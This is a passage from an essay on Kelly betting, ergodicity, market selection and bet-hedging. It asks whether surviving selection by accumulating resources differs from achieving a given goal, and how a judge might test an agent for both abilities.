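The physicist Ole Peters thinks it can, at least in part. If 1,000 gamblers each stake everything on the coin ten times, about six end up with $102,400 and the rest with nothing, an average of about $619 each. But each gambler makes only one sequence of bets, and none can collect the average. Peters calls a process *ergodic* if the average over many people at one time matches one person's average over a long time. A gambler's wealth is not ergodic when she keeps betting a share of it.

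In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters applies this to a coin game whose expected prize is infinite, though most people would pay very little to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained their reluctance by proposing that the utility of money grows like its logarithm. Peters points out that Bernoulli's formula is mathematically the same as the average growth rate over time of wealth that multiplies at each step. He therefore sees the logarithm as a description of how wealth grows, not a matter of taste. He objects that people who can choose any utility function can use it to justify reckless behaviour.

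Kelly had similarly written that his gambler maximizes the expected logarithm for reasons that have nothing to do with how he values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected winnings instead. On the 60% coin, he would stake the whole dollar every week, gain 20 cents a week on average and almost surely get ahead of anyone who staked less.

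Some evidence suggests that people adapt in this way. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) compared people's choices when gambles multiplied their wealth with the same people's choices when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Their choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility function in the first setting and a roughly linear one in the second, as expected if people were maximizing the growth of their wealth over time.

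Peters's critics answer that expected utility theory doesn't require the two averages to be the same. Samuelson's investors assign utility to their wealth at the end of the sequence, so their calculations already include compounding. Tom makes no mistake about how his money will probably grow. The experiment shows how some people bet, but it doesn't prove that Tom should bet like them.

Peters is right that expected wealth is a poor guide when wealth multiplies, but the logarithm isn't the only reasonable alternative. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* scores a strategy by its average log growth divided by the variability of that growth. By this measure, the best strategy for the 60% coin is not to bet at all. An agent that cares about long-term growth may still have to decide how much variability to accept along the way.

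### Agents that lose their resources

A defender of the Kelly strategy could point out that Dick will almost certainly end up with most of the money, whatever Tom and Harriet want or ought to want. If the same is true of machines, powerful agents will be those that pursue long-run growth, and machines that neglect it will eventually control a negligible share of the world's resources.

Biologists use a similar argument. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that most models of how organisms spread their risks are based on Kelly's, with a lineage in place of the gambler and possible environments in place of the horses. For example, if all of a desert plant's seeds sprout in the same year, one drought can end the lineage. A plant whose seeds sprout in different years produces fewer offspring in good years but is more likely to have descendants in a thousand years.

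*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, analyses a market in which investors divide their savings each period among assets that each pay out in only one state of the world. If all investors save the same share of their wealth, the market selects for those with the highest expected log growth. An investor who has accurate beliefs and acts like Dick will then survive, while one with equally accurate beliefs but different tastes for risk may lose everything to someone whose beliefs are wrong.

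Suppose one asset pays on heads, another pays on tails, and heads comes up 60% of the time. Investors put all their savings into the two assets, and the prices depend on how much money goes into each. A bold investor knows the true odds but puts 75% of her money on heads. A mistaken investor thinks the chance of heads is 65% and bets that share on it. If they start with equal amounts, the mistaken investor will typically have about 130 times as much as the bold one after 100 rounds, because the mistaken investor's bets are closer to the true odds even though the bold investor's beliefs are more accurate.

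In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save. They assumed that investors can trade claims on every possible event, and that the total amount of goods neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero. Under these conditions, survival depends on how patient investors are and how accurate their beliefs are, and no longer on their tastes for risk. If all are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs drive out the rest.

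Patience can make up for error, however. When each event is independent of earlier ones, an investor's chances depend on

ln γ − D,

where γ is her discount factor and D measures how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. The investors with the highest value survive. Someone who thinks the 60% coin has a 65% chance of heads has a D of about 0.0054. With γ = 0.96, she will still drive out an investor who knows the true odds but has γ = 0.95, because the difference in patience is worth about 0.0105. And if some events have no market, accurate beliefs may not protect an investor even when everyone is equally patient. For instance, an investor who is too optimistic about returns may save more than a realistic one and so end up richer.

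Selection also takes time. Ziemba gives the example of the Renaissance Medallion hedge fund, which makes thousands of trades lasting 3 to 8 seconds each, so a small advantage can show up quickly. By contrast, he describes a lottery system with an average advantage of 82.7%, almost all of it from rare jackpots. The Kelly strategy stakes only $65 of a $10 million fortune on each draw, and reaching a high chance of a large gain would take millions of years. Long before then, a war, a tax or a new law might change who holds the money. The survival argument therefore works best where agents face many similar bets in quick succession and can keep what they win.

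### Surviving and achieving a goal

Kelly, Samuelson, Blume and Easley were writing about money, so applying their results to a definition of intelligence requires a further inference. Their results seem to imply that surviving selection and achieving given goals are different standards, and that an agent can do well by one and badly by the other.

Suppose the gambler with $100 needs $200 for an operation and has time for only three bets. Breiman worked out the best strategy for problems of this kind, which here is to stake $50 first. If she wins, she should stake another $50, and if that bet loses, she should stake everything on the last one. If the first bet loses, she should stake everything on each of the other two. This gives her a 64.8% chance of getting the $200. In a market that lasted forever, a Kelly bettor would end up with her money, but the Kelly strategy gives her no chance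 of paying for the operation, because even three wins would leave her with only $172.80.

The impatient investor in Blume and Easley's market ends up with almost nothing because he chose to spend early, but he may have done as well as anyone could by his own standard, which gives less weight to later spending. The desert plant may outlast many cleverer organisms because it spreads its risks well, even though it can't solve any other problem, and a definition that counted only survival would rate it above those organisms.

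The survival argument still gives a judge a good reason to care about growth. Most long-term goals require resources, and an agent that goes bankrupt can't recover, however clever its later decisions are. An agent that couldn't preserve and increase its resources when its goal depended on them would lack an important ability. A judge can test for this ability by giving the agent some goals that require growth and others with an early deadline. An agent that handled both would be more capable than one that pursued growth regardless of its goal.

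Kelly's theorem also suggests that such a test needn't be long. His gambler's growth rate depends on how accurate the wire is, and a judge can measure accuracy without waiting for the winnings to grow. If one machine predicts games with 60% accuracy and another with 90%, a judge who counts their correct predictions over 20 games can tell which is which about 98% of the time.
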